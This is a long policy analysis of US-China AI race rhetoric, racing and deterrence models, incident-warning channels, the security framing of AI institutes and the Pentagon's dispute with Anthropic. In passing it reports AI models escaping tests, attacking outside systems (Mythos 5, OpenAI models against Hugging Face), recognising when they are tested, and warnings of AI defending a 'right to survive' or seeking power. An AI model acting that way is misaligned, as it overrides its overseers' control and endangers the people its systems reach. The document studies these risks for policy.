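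Katzke and Futerman admit that a government thinking only of its own survival may still race. In their example, American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so they go ahead. If they instead put the chance that China will build it at 5 per cent, they should wait. An exaggerated account of China's plans could therefore lead them to build it.

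The example also assumes that Chinese domination would be as bad as human extinction, an enmity of 1 in Armstrong and colleagues' terms. If it would instead be 40 per cent as bad, and China is as likely as the United States to lose control, the expected harm from waiting is equivalent to a 9 per cent chance of extinction, slightly less than the 10 per cent chance from going ahead. *China won't win the AI race*, a post on the forum LessWrong about how much worse a Chinese victory would be, sketches a case for racing if countries cannot coordinate. It calls this line of argument "sloppy" and such a race "tremendously regretful".

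Other models differ on whether restraint is possible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the winner takes everything and that a catastrophe would harm every player equally. The harm then cancels out when each player compares waiting with deploying, so they all race however severe it would be. Under these assumptions, neither hostile talk nor warnings of extinction would change much. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds conditions under which a moratorium would be in each country's interest, depending on factors such as the size of the winner's advantage and the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence.

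*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can develop AI at any speed from a pause to a flat-out race. When the danger from outrunning safety research is moderate, both racing and going at a safe pace are stable outcomes. Better safety research makes the safe pace easier to sustain, but a race remains possible even if the research advances almost as fast as AI can. Which outcome occurs may well depend on what each company expects the other to do. Talk of a race should therefore matter most when both outcomes are stable, although the paper is about companies and doesn't test the effect of rhetoric.

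Arguments about self-fulfilling races also have a long history in international relations. In a security dilemma, one state's defensive preparations look threatening to another, which responds with its own, leaving both less secure. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that race talk could create such a dilemma, and that each round of investment would then seem to confirm that the race was real all along.

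### Is China in the race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that China is not trying hard to build AGI first. If it already were, American talk of a race could hardly be a major cause. They find that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that the government has not invested heavily in a Manhattan-type project. Its priority is to spread existing AI through the economy. In their view, the race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

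Chinese policy documents give some support to doubts that China is racing to build AGI. According to Transformer, China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national plan for the technology, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's March 2026 five-year plan mentions only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't concentrated the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state project would probably require. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" because believing it could make it true.

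The word "fiction" is more accurate for claims about the Chinese state than for claims about Chinese industry. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and their models compete with American ones. The government could also change its policy. Rendall and colleagues write more carefully that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. A secret programme is also possible, but Katzke and Futerman argue that an American project would be hard to hide for reasons such as its energy use and supply chains, and these reasons apply equally to a Chinese one.

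American talk of a race may already be weakening the position of people in China who want more caution. Transformer reports that the policy researcher Samm Sacks was in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for those trying to argue for safety measures in China. This is one anecdote, but the effect is plausible, because American advocates of restraint face the same problem whenever a Chinese official promises that China will lead the world in AI.

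### The case for a secure lead

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for racing in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Katzke and Futerman quote his prediction that superintelligence would bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and that countries with it would completely dominate those without. He concluded that the survival of the free world was at stake. He also wanted the United States to have a large enough lead to give it time to deal with safety, because he thought a narrow lead would force it to rush. In the racing model, this is an argument for a large Δ.

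Later that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took up part of the idea, recommending "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This proposal is harder to defend as a safety measure, because it aimed to reach AGI quickly, and a fast project does not necessarily widen the lead. Katzke and Futerman add that most American politicians wanted a general technological advantage over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

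Critics doubt that a secure lead is achievable. Arbel and Tokson argue that knowledge about AI leaks so easily that the leader's progress often helps its rivals catch up. OpenAI revealed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. The release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has also accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of copying its models' abilities through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

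Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, because these depend on factories and expertise that rivals cannot easily copy. Aschenbrenner's supporters can therefore reply that the United States should restrict chips and guard model weights instead of just moving faster. This is their best answer to the problem of leaks, and it does not require hostile rhetoric, since a company can secure its weights without talking about dominating rivals.

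Even here, Katzke and Futerman argue that if spies can steal the project's results, the rival will keep up, and if they can't, the rival may feel compelled to attack before it loses for good. Keeping the project completely secret might avoid both outcomes, but Katzke and Futerman consider that unrealistic for something so large.

A lead also helps only if the leader uses the extra time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, uses a model in which development is safe as long as safety research stays ahead of capability. If the two get too close, the developer has to slow down. A racing country will be reluctant to do so, and its researchers will have less time to study each generation of AI before the next arrives. An advocate of a secure lead would have to say in advance when the country would pause development to use its lead. But politicians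 who have told voters that everything depends on winning will find it difficult to explain a pause.

### The argument for deregulation

Race talk may also affect safety through the law. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri examines what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win. He argues that even if there is a race, deregulation would make a country more secure only if a faster country could keep its lead, rules seriously slowed innovation, and the extra speed made the country safer overall. He rejects all three claims.

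He disputes the first with figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. The figures are old, from an index published in 2025, and test scores can hide large differences in computing power and in how useful models are at work. The figures show that one lead shrank quickly, but not that every future lead will.

Abiri's evidence on innovation is indirect, because most of the research concerns environmental rules. One review he cites found that these rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. Abiri also credits them with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD, which overstates their role, since many other things helped those companies. The comparison suggests that sensible AI rules need not cripple an industry, but it does not extend to a rule that kept every new model off the market for a year.

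His objection to the third claim is the most persuasive. Deregulation removes protections against the dangers that security officials worry about, including cyberattacks in the near term, biological weapons later, and eventually AI that people cannot control. Building a system before a rival does not make a country safer if that system harms it. If both countries drop their rules in response to each other, both become more exposed.

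Supporters of deregulation can still argue that a few months could be decisive if AI begins to improve itself, because a small lead might become permanent before anybody could copy the technology. Arbel and Tokson reply that self-improvement will probably run into diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, which would give competitors time to catch up. Nobody can settle this yet, but self-improvement as fast as the supporters describe would also create the conditions in which Katzke and Futerman expect control to be hardest.

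### Deterrence instead of victory

Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation published the 2023 extinction statement, made a different proposal with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argued that an American Manhattan Project for AI would provoke China and that states should instead deter each other from trying to dominate through superintelligence. A country that tried could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps with strikes on its data centres. They called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Transformer reports that Wang had taken out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* earlier that year, telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

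Katzke and Futerman see an attack on a country's AI project as one of the main dangers of a race, while Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of such an attack will prevent the race. This deterrence could make up for a lack of trust. In the invented example of the trust dilemma, a threat of sabotage might reduce the value of racing alone from 6 to 2. A government would then hold back if it thought the chance of its rival doing so was above 27 per cent, whereas before the threshold was 43 per cent.

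Deterrence works only if the threat is believable. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over computer work that looks harmless. They think a state might take that risk once its rival's AI was clearly improving itself rapidly, but by then there would be little time to avoid a mistake, and an attack might already come too late. They also note that many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, where an AI race could turn an existing dispute into a war.

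*Against racing to AGI* allows that carefully designed deterrence measures might still be useful alongside international cooperation. But talk of a race would make them harder to operate. Deterrence requires each side to believe that it will be left alone if it holds back, and a government that promises "global dominance" gives its rival little reason to believe that.

### Rhetoric or interests?

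Companies have strong reasons to race even if nobody mentions China, because they want customers, investment and skilled staff. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes that several senior safety researchers left leading laboratories in 2024, complaining that commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety. To show that rhetoric has an effect of its own, researchers would need cases in which the talk changed but these incentives did not.

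American policy changed sharply while talk of a race stayed much the same. Transformer describes how the Biden administration used the race with China to justify restricting chip exports, and how Trump's advisers used it to justify selling American technology as widely as possible. Companies split along similar lines. Anthropic, which does not sell chips, wants tighter controls, while Nvidia, which does, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. This suggests that interests often determine policy, and that people use talk of a race to justify it.

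In an early example of race talk, Transformer recounts, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided that this was just a sales pitch.

However, even a justification can affect what happens if it makes some choices easier to defend. When Hegseth accepted the risks of "imperfect alignment" in January 2026, he also said that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins", according to Arbel and Tokson. Trump likewise cited the American lead over China when he called off the signing of his AI order that May. Both men gave the race as a reason for less caution. They may have had other reasons, but they evidently expected this one to persuade people.

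There is clearer evidence so far that race talk is a way to weaken rules than that it causes racing. It probably does the most damage where governments are unsure of each other's intentions, since both the trust dilemma and the experiment suggest that people respond to what they think a rival is doing. The public may be harder to sway, as results for the nationalist article in GovAI's 2018 experiment suggest.

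Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, explains that people can race in earnest even if going fast is bad for them, just as chess champions may play aggressively even when there is no tournament. Competitors' haste therefore shows that they believe they are in a race, but not whether that belief came from their real interests or from hearing everyone else call it a race.

A better test would repeat Fernández Domingos and Han's game with the same rewards and risks but different descriptions of the other player. Some participants would be told they faced a hostile rival determined to dominate them, and others a competitor who was also worried about accidents. If the first group made more unsafe choices, only the descriptions could explain the difference. Company and government records would be even more useful. If a laboratory shortened its safety tests, its internal messages might show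 whether managers were thinking of China or of a local competitor.

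## Can rival states cooperate on loss of control while they compete?

Governments that compete over AI can still cooperate on loss of control, a danger that winning the competition would not remove. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The same month, American security agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale.

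### A danger to both sides

Suppose an American model gets out of a test and breaks into Chinese hospital networks looking for computing power. China suffers the damage, the American developer cannot stop the model, and officials in Beijing may mistake the break-in for an American attack. A quick warning from Washington could limit the harm and perhaps prevent retaliation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a similar reason for talking to China, saying the talks should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

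Misuse is harder to discuss because either government may be doing it. Each wants protection from the other's hackers but does not want to give up its own. Some kinds of misuse are also a common problem, since both countries would suffer if terrorists used AI to engineer a pathogen. Military AI divides them more directly, since a safeguard that slows one side's weapons may help the other.

Rival states only partly share an interest in preventing loss of control. A government that trusts its own engineers will worry mainly about its rival's systems and prefer rules that bind the rival. In Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, a disaster is equally bad for every team, but teams still cut their precautions to win.

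### What the superpowers did about nuclear accidents

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In a 1971 agreement, each promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. They could do this without trusting each other's intentions or giving up any weapons, and the Soviet stockpile roughly tripled over the next fifteen years.

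The United States also shared some safety knowledge with the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s, American officials spoke publicly about permissive action links, coded locks that prevent people from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation, in the hope that the Soviets would adopt something similar. The locks made an accident or a mutiny less dangerous without making the weapons more powerful.

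Scientists from both countries have appealed to this history. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings. Its main signatories, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Yoshua Bengio, credited scientific and governmental coordination with helping to avert "thermonuclear catastrophe" during the Cold War and called for the same effort on AI. At an earlier meeting, participants wanted governments to agree on red lines. If an AI system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy.

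The comparison has limits, starting with verification. Foreign sensors can detect a nuclear explosion, and satellites can count missile silos. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the picture does not show whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. An escape can be hard to spot even from close by. In AISI's July test, its security staff took three days to notice the attacks.

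Governments also owned their nuclear weapons, whereas companies own most frontier AI. No general federal law requires American developers to tell the government when a model escapes, so the government may have nothing to pass on to Beijing. The bills on incident reporting now in Congress would therefore help with diplomacy as well as domestic safety.

Sharing safety knowledge is also riskier in AI than with nuclear weapons. The Clinton administration reportedly refused a Chinese request for help with nuclear locks because helping might have revealed too much about American weapon design. In AI, safety and capability overlap much more. Safety researchers helped develop a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers, which also made chatbots useful enough to sell. A rival that learns how to test a model's hacking ability may also learn how to get its own models to hack better.

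Governments could begin by sharing less sensitive information, such as a common definition of an incident, contact details for the people on duty, and descriptions of warning signs. AISI has already published its finding that Mythos 5 kept attacking a person it could identify as a real outsider. Chinese developers can use that warning without learning how Anthropic trained the model.

### How China frames the risk

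The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so Chinese officials don't have to choose between the two quite as Peter Kyle did when he renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They also use the word to cover political control. In its 2024 requirements for generative AI, the standards committee TC260 told providers to be cautious about models that could deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. Wasil and Durgin note that the same requirements treat content that incites "the subversion of state power" as a main security risk. An American negotiator who agrees to cooperate on "AI security" therefore needs to establish which of these dangers the phrase covers.

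TC260 addressed loss of control more fully in its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024. The framework warns that AI might in future acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. The framework is guidance for industry and regulators, not a law with penalties.

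Chinese leaders have also brought AI into emergency planning. Their national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, lists AI security risks alongside cyberattacks and epidemics as dangers that authorities should prepare for. That April, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that China needed systems for early warning and emergency response in AI. Britain's public risk register, by comparison, treats AI only as a chronic risk. However, a brief mention in a general plan does not show that Chinese officials have rehearsed a response.

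Some Chinese warnings are older than the American debate of 2023. In 2020 Fang Bingxing, an engineer best known for helping build China's internet censorship system, wrote that AI systems might come to defend a "right to survive" and harm people to protect themselves. Researchers at Peking University have argued that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. Zhang Ya-Qin, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua, compared AI to nuclear technology and said it might have been best never to discover uranium.

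Wasil and Durgin found that American and Chinese experts describe much the same dangers, including self-replication and systems that escape human control. But they searched specifically for statements that acknowledge extreme risks, so their collection cannot show how common such views are in either country. The collection ends in mid-2024.

The two countries differ more clearly on what to do. In the American statements, senators warn that foreign adversaries and terrorists could misuse frontier AI, and officials propose writing standards with "like-minded countries". The Chinese government's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative proposes testing AI systems according to their level of risk, but also calls for open-source sharing, equal access and an international institution within the United Nations framework. In this view, American export controls are part of the governance problem because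 they deny a country the technology.

Beijing may well believe that loss of control is a real danger and also see an advantage in talking about it, as many American advocates do. An American sceptic can object that China loses little by calling for restraint, since limits on the most advanced systems would mainly slow the country in the lead. The objection has some force, but it does not explain why a Chinese standards committee would warn China's own companies about self-replicating models.

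### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

| Date | Meeting | Result | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park | Both countries endorsed a declaration that names problems of control as a risk | Any duty to act |
| May 2024 | Geneva | First official bilateral talks on AI risk | A joint statement or a date for more talks |
| November 2024 | Lima | Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons | A way to check |
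| May 2026 | Beijing | Bessent announced plans for an AI safety protocol | Agreed details |
| September 2026 | Washington | Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel | A public threshold for alerts |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | An explanation of how this would work |

At the Geneva talks, American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions. The talks therefore focused on disputes between the two countries, and no second round followed under Biden.

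The Lima agreement achieved more, probably because neither president wanted a machine to start a nuclear war and neither had to give up a weapon. But both it and the Shenzhen understanding concern command authority, so neither would protect against an AI system that deceived the humans in charge. Describing the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers more than nuclear weapons, but each side can decide what counts as "major". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work.

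The incident channel is the first bilateral measure that could deal directly with loss of control. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that Washington refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing to an "AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text does not use it. The difference is harmless in the dialogue's title but could cause confusion in a list of reportable incidents.

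The governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). That could help if an escaped system set off a military alarm before either government understood what had happened.

### One lead, two conclusions

American officials have cited their belief that the United States leads in AI both to justify talks with China and to reject combining efforts. At the Beijing summit in May, Bessent said the United States could hold talks on AI safety because "we are in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). On 26 September, the day after the White House announced the incident channel, Trump told reporters, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He compared warnings that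 AI could kill everyone to "hoaxes" such as climate change, and said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported Trump's refusal on 2 October, along with the White House accord. Trump rejected joint development and limits on AI, neither of which a warning system requires, but he did not cancel the channel. Bessent kept preparing for the next talks and said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release.

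Trump and Xi still disagreed in Shenzhen. Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's principle of human control is broader than anything the two have agreed on, but he did not say what China would do to uphold it.

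### What would count as an alert?

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Chinese commentators had noticed the same gap. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the negotiations. Its post, republished in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US-China AI dialogue in November discuss?"), says the two sides should first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to serious loss of control. They would then have to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do about a country that fails to report. The post specifically mentions models that escape.

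The attack on Hugging Face shows why it is difficult to define which incidents governments should warn each other about. People stopped the models, so a channel reserved for complete loss of control would not have been used. A rule requiring alerts about any unauthorised access would have covered the attack, but might also produce frequent alerts about minor faults. Each alert would reveal something about what a country's best models can do and how well its companies contain them. A government might therefore wait until it was sure a warning was needed, by which time the warning could be useless.

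Gilad Abiri, who wrote *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, proposed a more ambitious topic in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("US-China AI dialogue: what should they discuss next?"). He wants the governments to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The United States is badly placed to negotiate this because its own pre-release vetting is voluntary.

### Copying and chips

On 8 September, about two weeks before Xi arrived in Washington, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were among the six, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

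Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that in talks that July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the American official is right, sharing detailed tests is hard to defend in Washington because the questions and the models' answers could become training material, whereas incident reports can leave both out.

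Distillation can also create a safety problem, because a company that copies a model's abilities does not necessarily copy its safeguards. Both governments therefore have some reason to care how the copies behave, but they are unlikely to discuss this calmly while one of them calls distillation theft.

Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said on his return that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. In the same interview, he called American technological leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Supporters of the controls can argue that the restrictions leave fewer places to train a system that might escape. But Chinese officials have reason to suspect that safety is an excuse for holding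 their industry back, so they will be less willing to let Americans examine their models.

So far these disputes have limited what the two countries discuss but have not ended the talks. They agreed on a channel despite the accusations in September, and their leaders met despite the new chip rules. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes warm personal relations alongside unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls. Exchanging warnings is easier to sustain under these conditions than inspections or shared research.

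But they may be less secure than the nuclear hotline, because AI is now tied to wider negotiations over trade. The two teams discussed AI in September during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and Bessent, who speaks for the American side on AI, also negotiates over tariffs. This link gives AI safety a regular place on powerful officials' agenda, but it also lets either side withhold talks on the subject to win concessions on chips or soybeans. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle the future of their tariff truce.

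## What does a security framing leave out, and who gains power from it?

Handling AI's dangers through security institutions would have drawbacks even if the United States and China stopped competing over AI. Those institutions may neglect harms that do not threaten the state, approve military systems on weak evidence, or use powers meant for foreign enemies against a domestic critic.

### Harms outside the remit

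A security agency has little reason to investigate a hiring program that rejects older applicants, a warehouse system that sets an exhausting pace, or a chatbot that suppresses lawful political opinions. These can do people serious harm, but they aren't attacks on the country. Surveillance is harder for a security agency to investigate because the agency may be the one doing it. An institute that works with intelligence services can readily test whether foreign spies could extract data from a chatbot, but it will find it harder to ask whether its own partners are using AI to watch the public.

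The usual reply is that other bodies deal with these harms. When Peter Kyle took bias and freedom of speech out of AISI's remit in 2025, he told Parliament that his department was handling them elsewhere. Britain also has regulators for equality and data protection, with legal powers that AISI lacks. There is also a practical case for a narrow institute, because testing whether a model can help build a weapon takes rare skills and often a security clearance, and AISI has only a hundred or so technical staff.

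This works well for software that an employer or landlord buys, because a regulator can investigate the buyer, but less well for a bias in a general-purpose model that thousands of companies use. AISI sees many such models before release, under agreements that the equality regulator does not appear to have. AISI is therefore the body best placed to notice such a bias early, but Kyle told it not to look for one.

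The reply hardly applies in the United States, where the Trump administration cut back on concerns such as discrimination in both the government's guidance on AI risk and CAISI's tasks. But the security framing did not require this, since Biden's 2024 memorandum had covered both discrimination and weapons.

AI Now, which studies the power of technology companies, objected to the British renaming on different grounds. In the institute's statement, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, took AISI's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence. She welcomed the prospect of AISI investigating the risks, but warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" could clear these systems before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators to be insulated from industry partnerships. She did not mention discrimination,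 jobs or speech.

Her concern about independence was reasonable given the government's agreement with Anthropic, though AISI's frank report on the July 2026 attacks partly addresses it. Her concern about superficial scrutiny is harder to address, because hacking tests reveal little about whether a model used by the military can tell a tank from a school bus.

### How safe is safe enough?

Two months after the renaming, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accused AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism". They argued that these groups had replaced established safety-engineering terms with looser versions, which was helping to lower the standards for military AI.

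Their argument begins with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power. Starr argued that engineers can estimate how likely a reactor is to kill people, but a society has to decide how many deaths it will accept in exchange for electricity. He thought a country that left that decision to technical experts was behaving like an autocracy. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, which he compared to the ordinary risks of daily life.

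No legislature has set a similar limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that developers have filled the gap with their own judgement, and have used a supposed race with China and "speculative" existential risks to justify adopting AI quickly. In the process, they say, three terms have changed their meaning:

| Term | In established engineering | In AI development | The objection |
|---|---|---|---|
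| Safety | Preventing a system from harming people, the environment or critical assets | Making a model follow human intentions, or limiting its dangerous abilities | A model can do exactly what its users intend and still cause harm |
| Safety case | Evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for one use in a defined setting | A basis for setting safeguards, or for claiming that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" | Somebody has to set the target first, and "catastrophe" has no number attached |
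| Red-teaming | A staged attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond | Prompting a model to find harmful outputs | Without a defined use, testers cannot say how many failures are too many |

Engineers in older fields set numerical limits on how often a protective system may fail. The strictest of four standard "safety integrity levels" allows at most one failure in every 10,000 times the system is needed, and the loosest allows up to one in ten. The builder then writes a safety case to show that the system meets the chosen level.

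Khlaaf and Myers West think the borrowed words are dangerous because defence officials already trust them. An officer who hears that a model has a "safety case" may assume it has passed the usual military tests. Their main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate generative AI. When it ended, the Pentagon created a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" but gave few details of its testing methods. They also point to Gaza, where Israeli forces used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted Arabic when choosing targets, even though these models were known to be weak in Arabic.

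They argue convincingly that safety depends on use. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. Similarly, a good score on general puzzles is poor evidence that a model will identify targets correctly in a war. Their worry about the Pentagon also looks better founded now than it did in 2025, because Hegseth has accepted the risks of "imperfect alignment" and ordered deep cuts to the office that tests weapons.

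Khlaaf and Myers West have much less evidence that loose terminology caused any of this. They note that JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris just before he praised "reliable power plants", which depend on safety engineering. They conclude that AI researchers had detached the word "safety" from its older meaning. But Vance wanted fewer rules, and he might have said the same thing whatever researchers meant by the word. They do not identify any official who approved an unsafe system after misunderstanding a term.

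Some of their evidence that developers use the race to excuse weaker standards comes from opinion articles. One is by Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, who argued that same year against an American Manhattan Project for AI. The charge also doesn't fit the whole movement, which includes ControlAI, a group that wants to ban superintelligence. Their account of the nuclear age is too favorable. Starr's limit was itself a technologist's recommendation, and until the mid-1970s a single American agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

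Khlaaf and Myers West treated autonomous behaviour as speculation, a view that looks weaker since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face fifteen months after they wrote. Traditional safety methods may also struggle with models that can recognise a test. A valve's failure rate in tests is a good guide to its failure rate in use because the valve cannot recognise that it is being tested. Khlaaf and Myers West allow that capability tests can be useful when combined with systematic safety methods. A military buyer probably needs both a maximum failure rate for the particular job and a search for behaviour that the model may be hiding.

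### Tests that outsiders cannot see

Khlaaf and Myers West add that companies keep their models secret and armed forces classify how they use them, so outsiders may be unable to check the models or their use. This became a practical problem in June 2026, because the threshold in Trump's order was classified and the controls on Anthropic's Fable model were not published.

Secrecy can be justified in some cases. A detailed report on how a model helped to design a pathogen would be useful to anyone trying to make one, and legislators with security clearance can inspect such material on the public's behalf. AISI has also shown that an institute can publish its main findings while withholding the dangerous details. But officials can also use secrecy to avoid explaining a weak decision. When the Pentagon declared Anthropic a threat to national security in March 2026, the company did not see the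 reasoning until it sued. The government then filed the whole record on the court's public docket, so little in it can have needed protection.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for defence users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

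In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. This is close to Khlaaf and Myers West's position, although Anthropic is one of the companies they criticise. Anthropic also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that legislators had not foreseen.

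According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, the two sides disagreed more about who should decide than about what the Pentagon would do.

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats cast the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called the company "some out-of-control, Radical Left AI company". Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

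The formal designation followed on 3 March. Until then, the label had gone only to companies from adversary nations, such as China's Huawei, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026).

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael later added that Anthropic had expected officials to call for permission in real time if they needed an exception to its rules.

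A commander has good reason to avoid a supplier that might withhold permission during a battle. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed that judges must be able to review national-security claims, but argued that a company creates "operational uncertainty" if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical technology. Elected governments also have a much better claim than company executives to decide how a country fights.

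### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic had to go to two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found no basis for Michael's main fear, because Anthropic could not access a model once it was running on a Pentagon system, and the Pentagon tested each new version before using it. The government no longer disputed these facts, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It relied instead on a loss of trust, which it blamed partly on Anthropic's statements to the press.

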